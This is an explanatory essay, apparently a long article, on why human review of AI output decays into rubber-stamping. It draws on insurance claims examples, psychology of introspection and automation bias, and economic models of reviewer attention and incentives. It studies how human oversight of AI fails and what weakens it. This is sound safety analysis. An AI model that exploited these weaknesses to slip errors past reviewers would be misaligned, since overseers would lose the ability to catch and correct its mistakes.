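# Why human review of AI output fails when reviewers cannot tell thinking from rubber-stamping

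## What a human review step is supposed to do

Human review of AI output is a safeguard in which a person must accept, change or reject what an AI system has produced before it takes effect. Insurers, hospitals, universities and software companies use it, often under the name "human in the loop". The required step is an approval workflow, usually supported by a named owner and an escalation tier. The named owner is recorded as answerable for the system or the decision. The escalation tier is a higher level of review for doubtful or high-stakes cases. An organisation can have all of this and still let bad output through because the person at the approval step has stopped judging it.

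Suppose an AI system in an insurance company's claims office reads each claim, the customer's policy and any receipts, then drafts a decision to pay, pay in part or refuse, with a short reason. A clerk sees the draft and approves it, edits it or refers it to a panel of senior adjusters. A manager is the named owner.

Real offices work much like this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for food-spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars. Seven AI agents check the customer's cover, the weather and any signs of fraud, and set the payout. One of them then summarizes the others' decisions for a person, who makes the payment decision. The process takes less than five minutes from the customer's filing to that final review. In Allianz's German pet insurance, by contrast, software handled 49.7%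 of claims from start to finish in 2025. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that staff receive the cases the system is uncertain about, so this is an escalation tier in which the system selects the cases. The European insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

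### What each part contributes

The clerk's job is to catch mistakes in individual claims, such as a misread date or an exclusion that the AI overlooked. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide such work into monitoring and intervening, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. The clerk therefore has to notice a problem and be able to act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) worked out conditions for this, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The clerk must be able to change the outcome, see the relevant facts, control their own conduct, and want to catch mistakes more than to clear the queue. A well-designed screen and a sensible job description can supply the power and the facts, but self-control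 and intentions depend on the clerk and can't be confirmed from an organisation chart.

Naming the manager as the system's owner gives someone with authority a reason to care whether it works, and gives a wronged customer someone to hold accountable. The panel brings time and expertise to claims that the clerk cannot settle. But the panel hears only the claims that the clerk refers, and the manager relies mostly on the log. If the clerk doesn't notice a problem with a claim, the panel won't hear it and the manager will see nothing unusual.

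For each claim, the log contains the clerk's name, a time and a click on "approve". The entry is the same whether or not the clerk checked the receipts against the policy. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, asks for a record of how the human was involved, which a click does not supply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "tracking" to mean that a system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons, and "tracing" to mean that one can follow the behaviour back to a human who understood it and could influence it. A name in the log is no evidence of tracking, and it only partly establishes tracing, because the person it identifies may not have understood the claim.

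### Engaged review and rubber-stamping

In an engaged review, the decision depends on the reviewer's own assessment, so the reviewer would probably have treated a wrong output differently. Rubber-stamping is approving an output when the reviewer would have approved it in the same way even if it had been wrong. Both definitions are counterfactual, meaning that they depend on what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise.

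Suppose an AI correctly drafts a $250 insurance payment for food that spoiled after a storm, and a clerk approves it. The clerk was reviewing only if they would have stopped the payment had the policy lapsed a week before the storm and the AI missed it. If they would have approved it anyway, they were rubber-stamping, even though the real customer was owed the money. One correct payment can't show which the clerk was doing, because both kinds of approval look the same until a draft is wrong.

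The test applies separately to each kind of error. Someone who always checks dates but never checks sums is reviewing for lapsed policies and rubber-stamping the arithmetic. The test includes the word "probably" because a careful reviewer can still miss an error, such as a forged receipt good enough to fool any adjuster. The reviewer's doubts must also be able to change the decision. University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives the example of a member of staff who sees a summary of a student's enquiry and the options to approve, edit or refer. If approval takes one click while rejection takes several steps or a written justification, the workflow favours approval before anyone has read the case. If a clerk in such a system suspects an error but approves anyway to get through the queue, the suspicion has no effect on the outcome.

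Being present is one of three things people often mistake for engaged review. Under the definition, a qualified person with the right permissions may still be passing everything. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recounts an appeal case in which a lawyer filed citations to non-existent judgments without catching them, and the trial court then relied on them in an order that the appeal court vacated. The people responsible for reading the filing were all present.

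Time spent is a better sign of review, because nobody can assess a claim in one second. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore says that effective review requires allowing more time than a competent reviewer needs. But a reviewer who has enough time may still not review. A clerk can spend four minutes confirming that every box on the form is filled in without checking anything that would reveal a lapsed policy.

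The feeling of having thought about a case is the hardest of the three to set aside, because the reviewer reports it sincerely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident while missing silent defects, which are faults that produce no error message. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would distinguish a sound program from a faulty one. They presumably felt that they had done the work, but a silent defect would not have changed what they did. The study concerns code, but the clerk who confirms that every box is full is in much the same position, because that check can also pass when there is a fault.

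### Why attention slips

Psychologists have two terms for what happens to people who work alongside a reliable machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A clerk shows it by reading "refuse: outside cover" and agreeing without opening the policy. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has so far been reliable. After six good months, a clerk who used to open every receipt might open one in ten. Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that people come to trust a reliable machine, and that trust makes them complacent. Competing tasks can cause complacency as well as boredom. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that it arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated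 task for their attention, as it does for a claims clerk who also answers the telephone.

A third term, self-monitoring, means a person's tracking of their own thinking, including how sure they are and how hard they are working. Psychologists call it metacognitive monitoring. A clerk relies on it to decide when a claim needs a second look or when to take a break. Clerks also need it to escalate cases, because they refer a doubtful case only after noticing their doubt.

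*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the underlying problem. It describes process-plant control rooms where automation left operators to watch that the system was working and, if it was not, to take over or call someone more experienced. Companies had installed the machines because they did the job better than the operators, and then asked the operators to check that the machines were doing it well. Bainbridge observed that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time, and that the skills they and their more experienced colleagues would need in an emergency fade without practice. Plants tried to hold operators' attention by requiring a written log, but this did not solve the problem because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

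A claims clerk with the policy and the receipts on screen can redo the AI's work one claim at a time, if the queue leaves enough time. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible, which is too strong for a claims office, because her operators had no way to check a fast computer's decisions in real time. Her point about how long reliability affects attention still applies, as does her warning that requiring people to keep a record does not make them pay the attention the record is meant to show.

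### What the approval rate leaves open

Managers who want to know whether review is working often look first at the approval rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers accept, but they can learn little from it. Suppose the AI drafts 10,000 decisions and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. That error rate is realistic. *Flow-by-Flow* cites clinical summaries written by language models, of which 1.47% contained hallucinations (invented content) and 3.45% contained omissions.

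Reviewer A rejects 90% of the wrong drafts and 0.5% of the good ones. That is 180 wrong drafts and 49 good ones, or 229 in total. Reviewer B also rejects 229 drafts but picks them at random. Since 2% of all drafts are wrong, about five of the drafts B rejects will be wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts rejected | 229 | 229 |
| Approval rate | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Wrong drafts stopped, of 200 | 180 | about 5 |
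| Good drafts rejected, of 9,800 | 49 | about 224 |
| Wrong drafts approved | 20 | about 195 |

Reviewer A cuts the error rate among decisions that go out from 2% to 0.2%. Reviewer B leaves it at 2%, and B's rejections delay about 224 sound decisions. Despite those rejections, B is also a rubber-stamper by the definition above, because B's approvals don't depend on whether a draft is wrong.

Two other rates distinguish A from B. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer stops, is 90% for A and about 2.3% for B. The false-rejection rate, the share of good outputs that a reviewer rejects, is 0.5% for A and again about 2.3% for B. Equal rates indicate that a reviewer is choosing at random. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) also treats oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that scores an observer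 by hits and false alarms together.

The algebra is short. Write *e* for the error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-rejection rate. The share of drafts that a reviewer rejects is then

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The log records only *r*. Even if the manager somehow knows *e*, they have one equation with two unknowns. With 229 rejections and 200 wrong drafts, the catch rate could be anywhere from 0%, if all 229 rejected drafts were good, to 100%, if only 29 were.

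A very high approval rate can still reveal a bad reviewer. Reviewers cannot stop more wrong drafts than they reject, so *c* cannot exceed *r* divided by *e*. A clerk who approves 99.5% of these drafts rejects 50, and has caught at most a quarter of the errors. A clerk who approves everything has caught none. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the same point about operators who never override a machine with a known error rate above zero. But a low approval rate does not show that a reviewer is good. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of desirable oversight, and the rates measured in *EduPanel* (2026) support this. Experts in that study checked an AI system that assesses teaching videos, with known errors planted among its outputs. They caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of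 the correct outputs. A claims clerk with those rates would reject 1,068 of the 10,000 drafts, nearly five times as many as Reviewer A, and would look more vigilant to a manager reading the log, but would stop only 88 wrong drafts compared with A's 180.

Computing a catch rate requires knowing which drafts were wrong. An ordinary log doesn't show this, because a missed error and a sound approval are recorded the same way. An office can therefore employ someone like Reviewer B for years without realizing it.

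### Four views of the failure

There are four main views of why human review fails and what to do about it. The first is that reviewers cannot observe their own disengagement, so asking them to stay alert or to escalate when unsure relies on a signal they may not get. The second is that reviewers have good reason to ration attention, because close checking takes effort and most drafts are right. The third is that approval structures assign responsibility for a decision without making anyone judge it. The fourth is that people should not approve each AI action but should instead put their effort into other parts of controlling the system. The disagreements are about whether reviewers can tell when they have stopped thinking, whether second reviewers, named owners and panels add any judgment, what approval records prove, and whether an organisation can make a review step work and show that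 it does.

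## First view: reviewers cannot observe their own disengagement

On the first view, a conscientious clerk may rubber-stamp a claim and sincerely believe they assessed it, because nothing felt different when they stopped judging.

The argument runs as follows:

1. People do not watch themselves judge. They infer that they have judged from cues, such as how easily an answer came, how familiar it looks and whether it feels right.
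2. A fluent AI draft supplies those cues without any judging. It reads smoothly, resembles hundreds of earlier drafts that were correct, and comes with a reason.
3. A clerk who has only read the draft can therefore have the same feeling as a clerk who has checked it.
4. A sign-off that rests on this feeling is weak evidence that anyone assessed the claim.

For half a century, psychologists have studied how people infer their own mental states. The evidence on how AI output affects those inferences is newer and more limited.

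### People's accounts of their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they chose something, people work out a plausible reason and report that. In one of the studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

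Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited this hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

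These results led Nisbett and Wilson to a strict test of self-knowledge. Someone's account of their own reasons shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess based on a general description of the situation. In one study, participants read a file about a woman, rated her on four qualities, and said how much various facts in the file had influenced each rating. Their accounts bore little relation to the facts' real influence on their ratings of liking (a correlation of −0.31), sympathy (0.14) and flexibility (0.11). Their accounts were much more accurate for intelligence (0.94), but outsiders who had never seen the file did slightly better (0.98).

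A clerk's explanation could easily fail that test. A clerk asked why they approved a refusal might answer that the policy excludes flood damage, but anyone who knew the job and the claim would guess the same reason. The answer therefore doesn't show whether the clerk weighed the exclusion or read "refuse: outside cover" and agreed. The clerk may also be quite sure that this was their reason. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to feel most certain about their reasons when the possible reasons are few, noticeable and plausible, and a draft that gives one short reason meets all three conditions.

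The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics later reanalysed the study with the woman's file and found signs that participants had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people often report their reasons correctly, especially in trades that teach explicit rules, such as car repair. Claims handling teaches such rules too, so an adjuster's account may often be right, but an adjuster can also recite the rule on exclusions without having applied it to the claim.

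### Choice blindness

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but it can't identify which shoppers gave a false explanation. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify false explanations from individuals. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

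Participants immediately noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%), and no more than 26% including those they mentioned only afterwards. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people immediately noticed no more than 27% of swaps. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces they had really chosen. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been the reason for the choice. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even for flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

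An organisation that suspects rubber-stamping might require a written reason with every approval. These experiments suggest that a reviewer's reason, however fluent and confident, may not be what led to the decision. The requirement may still be useful because a manager can check a clerk's reason against the policy, whereas there is no such standard for preferring one face to another.

Psychologists disagree about whether participants fail to notice the swaps. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found in three experiments that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Participants' pupils also widen on swapped trials whether or not they report the swap. Some of them may therefore detect the mismatch but hesitate to mention it. If so, reviewers may know more about their own decisions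 than they report, which weakens the claim that they cannot tell thinking from rubber-stamping. Their manager, however, still has only the reports. If people hesitate to contradict an experimenter who seems competent, they may also hesitate to contradict an AI system with a good record.

### Lapses that people notice only when asked

Research on mind wandering deals with attention more directly. *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* distinguishes "tuning out", when people know their minds have drifted, from "zoning out", when they do not. Experimenters measure lapses by having participants press a key whenever they catch themselves drifting, and by interrupting them from time to time to ask where their attention was. In *Side effects of monaural beat stimulation during sustained mental work*, the interruptions came 25 to 35 seconds apart during a task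 with a stream of digits. Participants who said they were off task then had to say whether they had been aware of it. The researchers dropped one participant from this analysis for claiming to have been aware every time, which they considered unrealistic.

Michael Sayette, Erik Reichle and Jonathan Schooler used both measures in *Lost in the sauce* (2009), a study of 54 male social drinkers. Half drank alcohol and half a placebo, and then they read part of *War and Peace* from a screen, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *New Pitt Study on Alcohol Reveals Drinkers Not Only Zone Out*. The men who had drunk alcohol were more likely to be zoning out when interrupted and, allowing for that increase, less likely to catch themselves doing it. The same condition can cause more lapses and make each one harder to notice. On the first view, a long run of correct AI drafts affects a reviewer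 in both ways, though an experiment with alcohol can't establish that.

People catch many of their own lapses. *Mind-blanking* cites earlier studies in which participants caught themselves between 1.53 and 1.95 times for every lapse researchers found by interrupting them. The ratio doesn't show what share of lapses people miss, because interruptions sample only a few moments.

Experimenters learn about these lapses by asking participants, who can then say that their minds were elsewhere. This is evidence against the strong version of the first view, that people cannot observe their own disengagement, but it fits a weaker version, that they often don't observe it until prompted. The prompt would have to come quickly, because *How Do You Know If You Were Mind Wandering?* cites experiments in which people completely forgot something within a second or two. A clerk who certifies at five o'clock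 that they reviewed the day's claims is relying on much older memories.

Reviewers can rubber-stamp even when their minds aren't wandering. A clerk can read every word of the AI's summary attentively and never ask whether it is true. If interrupted and asked where their attention was, the clerk would truthfully say it was on the task.

### Why fluent output feels like a judgment

The psychologists Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson use the term meta-reasoning for the way people monitor and control their thinking as they work on a problem. When people come up with an answer, they also have a feeling of how right it is, and the stronger that feeling, the less they tend to reconsider. The feeling depends partly on how easily the answer came to mind, which is an imperfect guide to whether it is correct.

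A clerk working without AI gets a claim for food that spoiled in a power cut. The policy covers storms but excludes planned outages, and the file doesn't make clear which caused the cut. Getting stuck cues the clerk to reread the clause and perhaps call the power company. An AI draft that opens with "storm damage, pay $250" removes that cue, because the clerk has an answer before reaching the difficulty.

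*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes recent research in which instant, fluent answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally makes people check, especially in novices. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, argue that people treat a chatbot's fluency and coherence as informative, so their confidence can rise without any gain in reliability. They propose this as a research framework and did not test it on reviewers.

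Some experimental evidence suggests that users can pick up an AI system's confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped using it. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

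### Shaw and Nave's experiments with a faulty chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with confident AI answers that are often wrong. They ran three experiments, totaling 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Each participant faced seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

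Participants with access to the chatbot, a version of ChatGPT, could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way. It was wrong about half the time.

The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without the chatbot. The rest could use the chatbot and consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

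The press has reported two figures for how often people followed wrong AI answers. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* gives 73.2%, while Shaw says "over 80%" in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*. Shaw's figure slightly overstates the 79.8% found in the first experiment. The 73.2% figure pools all three experiments, some of which included conditions that discouraged copying. In the pooled data, participants rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

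Both figures count only the trials in which participants opened the chatbot and it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where its answer was wrong, so they opened it and followed its answer on about 42% of those puzzles. Reviewers in an office where every case arrives with a draft attached have no equivalent of leaving the chatbot closed.

The third experiment, with 450 participants, tested whether motivation would help. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, along with immediate feedback on whether they were right. The others received neither the rewards nor the feedback. The table gives the share of puzzles solved in the first and third experiments, including puzzles on which participants had access to the chatbot but didn't open it.

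| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice after consulting the chatbot from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still scored about 19 percentage points lower than they did without it. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. A claims clerk might get a bonus for accuracy, but rarely learns within seconds whether an approval was right.

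Time pressure had the opposite effect. In the second experiment, with 485 participants, a 30-second limit cut accuracy on puzzles with the chatbot available from 51.9% to 38.9%. Participants followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but in the pooled data people under the limit rejected a wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it. Some of that rise was justified. Participants with the chatbot, which was right on half the puzzles, solved about 51%, compared with 45.8% for those without it. But their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy, and it didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong advice. When Shaw and Nave measured confidence puzzle by puzzle in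 the third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, a ten-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes it as adopting the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Shaw describes it similarly, as a belief, in an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*. Their experiments didn't measure whether participants recognized the transfer. The data fit the first view, but they fit equally well with participants who knowingly opened a chat window, asked for the answer and typed it in, and who were confident because they trusted the source.

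Some more direct evidence suggests that people overlook an AI's part in a decision. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), people used a tool that pointed out which choices a language model had made in their joint work, and several said they were surprised by how many choices the model had made or how indirectly it had made them. This is only a handful of comments, but they concern whether people notice the AI's part, which Shaw and Nave did not measure.

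### What a sign-off is worth

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a clerk engaged with a particular claim, and then reads the clerk's statement, "I reviewed it." How much the statement should change the manager's estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an engaged clerk would make the statement divided by the probability that a disengaged clerk would.

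Take some invented figures. If 98% of engaged reviewers say "I reviewed it" and so do 95% of disengaged ones, the ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. The probability that the clerk was engaged becomes

(0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.508.

The statement has raised the manager's estimate from 50% to about 51%. A hundred such statements may add little more, because a disengaged clerk who makes the statement once will probably make it every time for the same reason.

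A caught error would be far more informative. In the earlier example, Reviewer A stopped 90% of wrong drafts and Reviewer B, who rejected drafts at random, stopped about 2.3%. If the manager thinks a reviewer is equally likely to resemble A or B, and then sees that reviewer stop a draft known to be wrong, the probability that the reviewer resembles A rises from 50% to about 97.5%.

The sign-off argument depends almost entirely on the 95%. If only half of disengaged reviewers said "I reviewed it", the statement would raise the manager's 50% to about 66%, a useful increase. Experiments that compare people's ratings of their own engagement with measured engagement can help find the real figure. A high figure could arise because some disengaged reviewers don't know they have stopped judging and others know but won't admit it. An organisation can make admission safer by not punishing it, but that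 doesn't help reviewers who don't know they have disengaged.

Escalation has the same weakness, because a clerk whose doubt is removed by the draft won't refer the case. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect named in its title even when the advice is wrong.

### Knowing a judgment by making it

Some philosophers would object that the first view misunderstands self-knowledge. Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a war, you answer by thinking about whether a war is likely, not by searching your mind for a belief. Richard Moran developed the point, arguing that people know what they believe because they make up their own minds, and that they speak about their beliefs with the authority of someone deciding a question. On this account, a clerk who wants to know whether they judge a claim to be covered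 needs only to consider the claim, not whether the judgment feels easy or right.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the psychology shows that people don't know their own minds. The shoppers in the stocking study were wrong about why they preferred the right-most pair, but nothing suggests that they were wrong about which pair they preferred. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about.

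But a manager who relies on a sign-off needs to know more than what the clerk believes. They also need to know whether the clerk would probably have decided differently if the draft had been wrong, as in an engaged review. The clerk can't settle this by judging the claim, because that doesn't show how they would have responded to a different draft. Looking at the claim again later would produce a new judgment, perhaps a good one, but wouldn't show whether they made one at the time.

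A clerk who defers to the AI's output that a claim is not covered comes to believe it. Asked whether the claim is covered, the clerk will sincerely answer "no" without hesitation, and Moran's account gives no reason to doubt that this is what they believe. The clerk can therefore know their own conclusion without having done anything to test it.

The objection does suggest a better question for the approval screen. Clerks who are asked "Did you review this claim?" have to report on themselves, and the first view gives reason to distrust such reports. Asking "Was the power cut planned?" directs them to the file, and a clerk who doesn't know has to find out or guess. But if the draft already contains an answer, the clerk can copy it.

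## Second view: reviewers ration attention for good reasons

A clerk with 120 drafts to clear in a day can't study them all, and knows that nearly all are right. On the second view, a clerk who skims most of them is responding sensibly to the job. The fault lies in the number of drafts, the time allowed for each, the targets and the incentives, and a more conscientious person in the same post would soon work the same way.

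Economists call this rational inattention, a term from Christopher Sims's 2003 work. People treat their attention as scarce and direct it where they expect it to do the most good. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies the idea to academic reviewers. The idea fits a claims office at least as well, because an insurer can roughly estimate the cost of both attention and mistakes.

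### When a check is worth making

A draft is worth checking when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of checking.

Suppose 2% of the drafts are wrong, a six-minute check catches 70% of the wrong ones, and each error that gets through costs the insurer £500. A check then saves 0.02 × 0.7 × £500 = £7 on average. Six minutes of the clerk's time cost £4, so the insurer wants the check.

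The clerk bears perhaps 5% of the loss, as a smaller bonus or an awkward conversation, but the whole £4 cost of checking, as effort and six minutes lost on the queue. The clerk skips the check because it brings them £0.35 and costs them £4. With these pay-offs, checking would be worthwhile for the clerk only if more than about 23% of drafts were wrong. For the insurer, the break-even error rate is about 1.1%.

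If the AI improves until only 0.5% of drafts are wrong, a check saves £1.75, and even the insurer should check a sample instead of every draft. Part of the sample should go to the claims where a mistake would cost most. The rest should be random, so that the insurer can tell whether the error rate is still 0.5%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard formula to AI drafts. By that formula, the insurer would need 261 thorough audits in a row without an error just to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.1%.

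Lijo also lets the checker decide how long to look. In this model, the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A κ of five minutes gives a 70% chance in six minutes, which matches the example. Ignoring the cost of repairs, the best time to spend on each draft is then about 5.5 minutes at a 2% error rate, two minutes at 1%, and none below about 0.67%. A clerk who spends less time checking a more accurate system's drafts may therefore be doing what a well-informed employer would ask. But as long as some checking is worthwhile, about 0.67% of all drafts go out with an error the clerk missed, however good the AI is, because the clerk spends less time checking as the AI improves.

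This argument assumes the clerk knows the error rate. In Lijo's own example, where an error takes ten hours to put right, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task but loses the organisation 33.5 minutes overall. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs. When told the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none.

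Experiments with people also support this view. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 731 participants solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explaining the AI's answers led people to accept fewer wrong ones on hard mazes, because reading the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations did not have this effect on easy mazes. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more.

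*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives a similar rule for readers who can also ignore the AI's output. They do best to check the output when the AI is moderately reliable, trust it when the AI is more reliable than that, and ignore it when the AI is less reliable. If checking takes enough effort, it is never the best choice.

### Paying reviewers to check

A reviewer can have good reason to follow an AI system that is less accurate than they are. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that someone who gains γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one and spends effort worth λ on working it out will accept the AI's answer whenever

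*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(human right) − λ/(γ + β).

If a right answer earns £1, a wrong one costs £1 and the effort saved by following the system is worth 10p, a reviewer who knows all the odds and reasons correctly will follow it even when it is up to five percentage points less accurate than they are.

Paying reviewers to work independently can make them rely less on AI without making them more accurate. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to label up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept the AI's label or work out the answer themselves. With ordinary pay, they accepted the AI's label for 50.5% of the images. A flat bonus for working out the right answer cut this to 13.0%, but accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%. Some participants chose to work out the answer, then entered the AI's label anyway to collect the bonus. Another group, which could earn a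 bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence, reached 65.3% accuracy. On images that people usually label better than the AI, their accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The overall changes in accuracy were small, but they suggest that an office should be careful about rewarding visible effort.

Paying reviewers for correct results gets more expensive as the AI improves. In the claims example, a check raises the chance of a correct decision by 1.4 percentage points. A bonus for every correct decision would have to be about £286 to make £4 of effort worthwhile, and a clerk who checked nothing would still collect it on 98% of claims. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.5%, the bonus would have to be about £1,143. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme based only on the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to sustain effort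 grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

The result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua found a similar trade-off using a model of human effort in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, and also studied recruiters who screened résumés with AI help. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert.

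Yin and colleagues propose paying people to catch planted errors. If the insurer planted errors in 5% of drafts and paid about £114 for each one caught, a check would be worth £4 to the clerk however good the AI became. This works only if the clerk can't tell which drafts contain planted errors.

Bonuses don't always make reviewers more careful, though. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who worked without AI help were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. A bonus made no significant difference to raters with AI help either. The raters may already have been trying as hard as they could. By contrast, when money was at stake, participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* asked for AI advice less often, and those who had advice available were right more often.

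### Too many drafts and too little time

*Flow-by-Flow* states the limit on volume as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time each needs and *C* the reviewers' total time. A clerk with 120 drafts at six minutes each needs 12 hours. In a seven-hour shift, the clerk can check 70 drafts properly and pass the other 50 unread, or spend three and a half minutes on every draft. By Lijo's formula, the shorter checks catch about half of all the errors, while checking 70 drafts properly catches about 41%. If the drafts all look equally risky, the clerk therefore catches more errors by checking every draft briefly.

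*Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions came with fewer hours for each application. With less time, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

A queue also makes each check more expensive. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, a minute spent on one output delays everything behind it, so reviewers check only the outputs that look riskiest, and become choosier as the queue grows. If spending six minutes on one claim causes delays worth £4 to the customers behind it, the check costs £8 in total and is no longer worth the £7 it saves. This selective checking works only if a quick look reveals which drafts are risky. Shaw and Nave's participants were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, which gives reason to doubt that it does.

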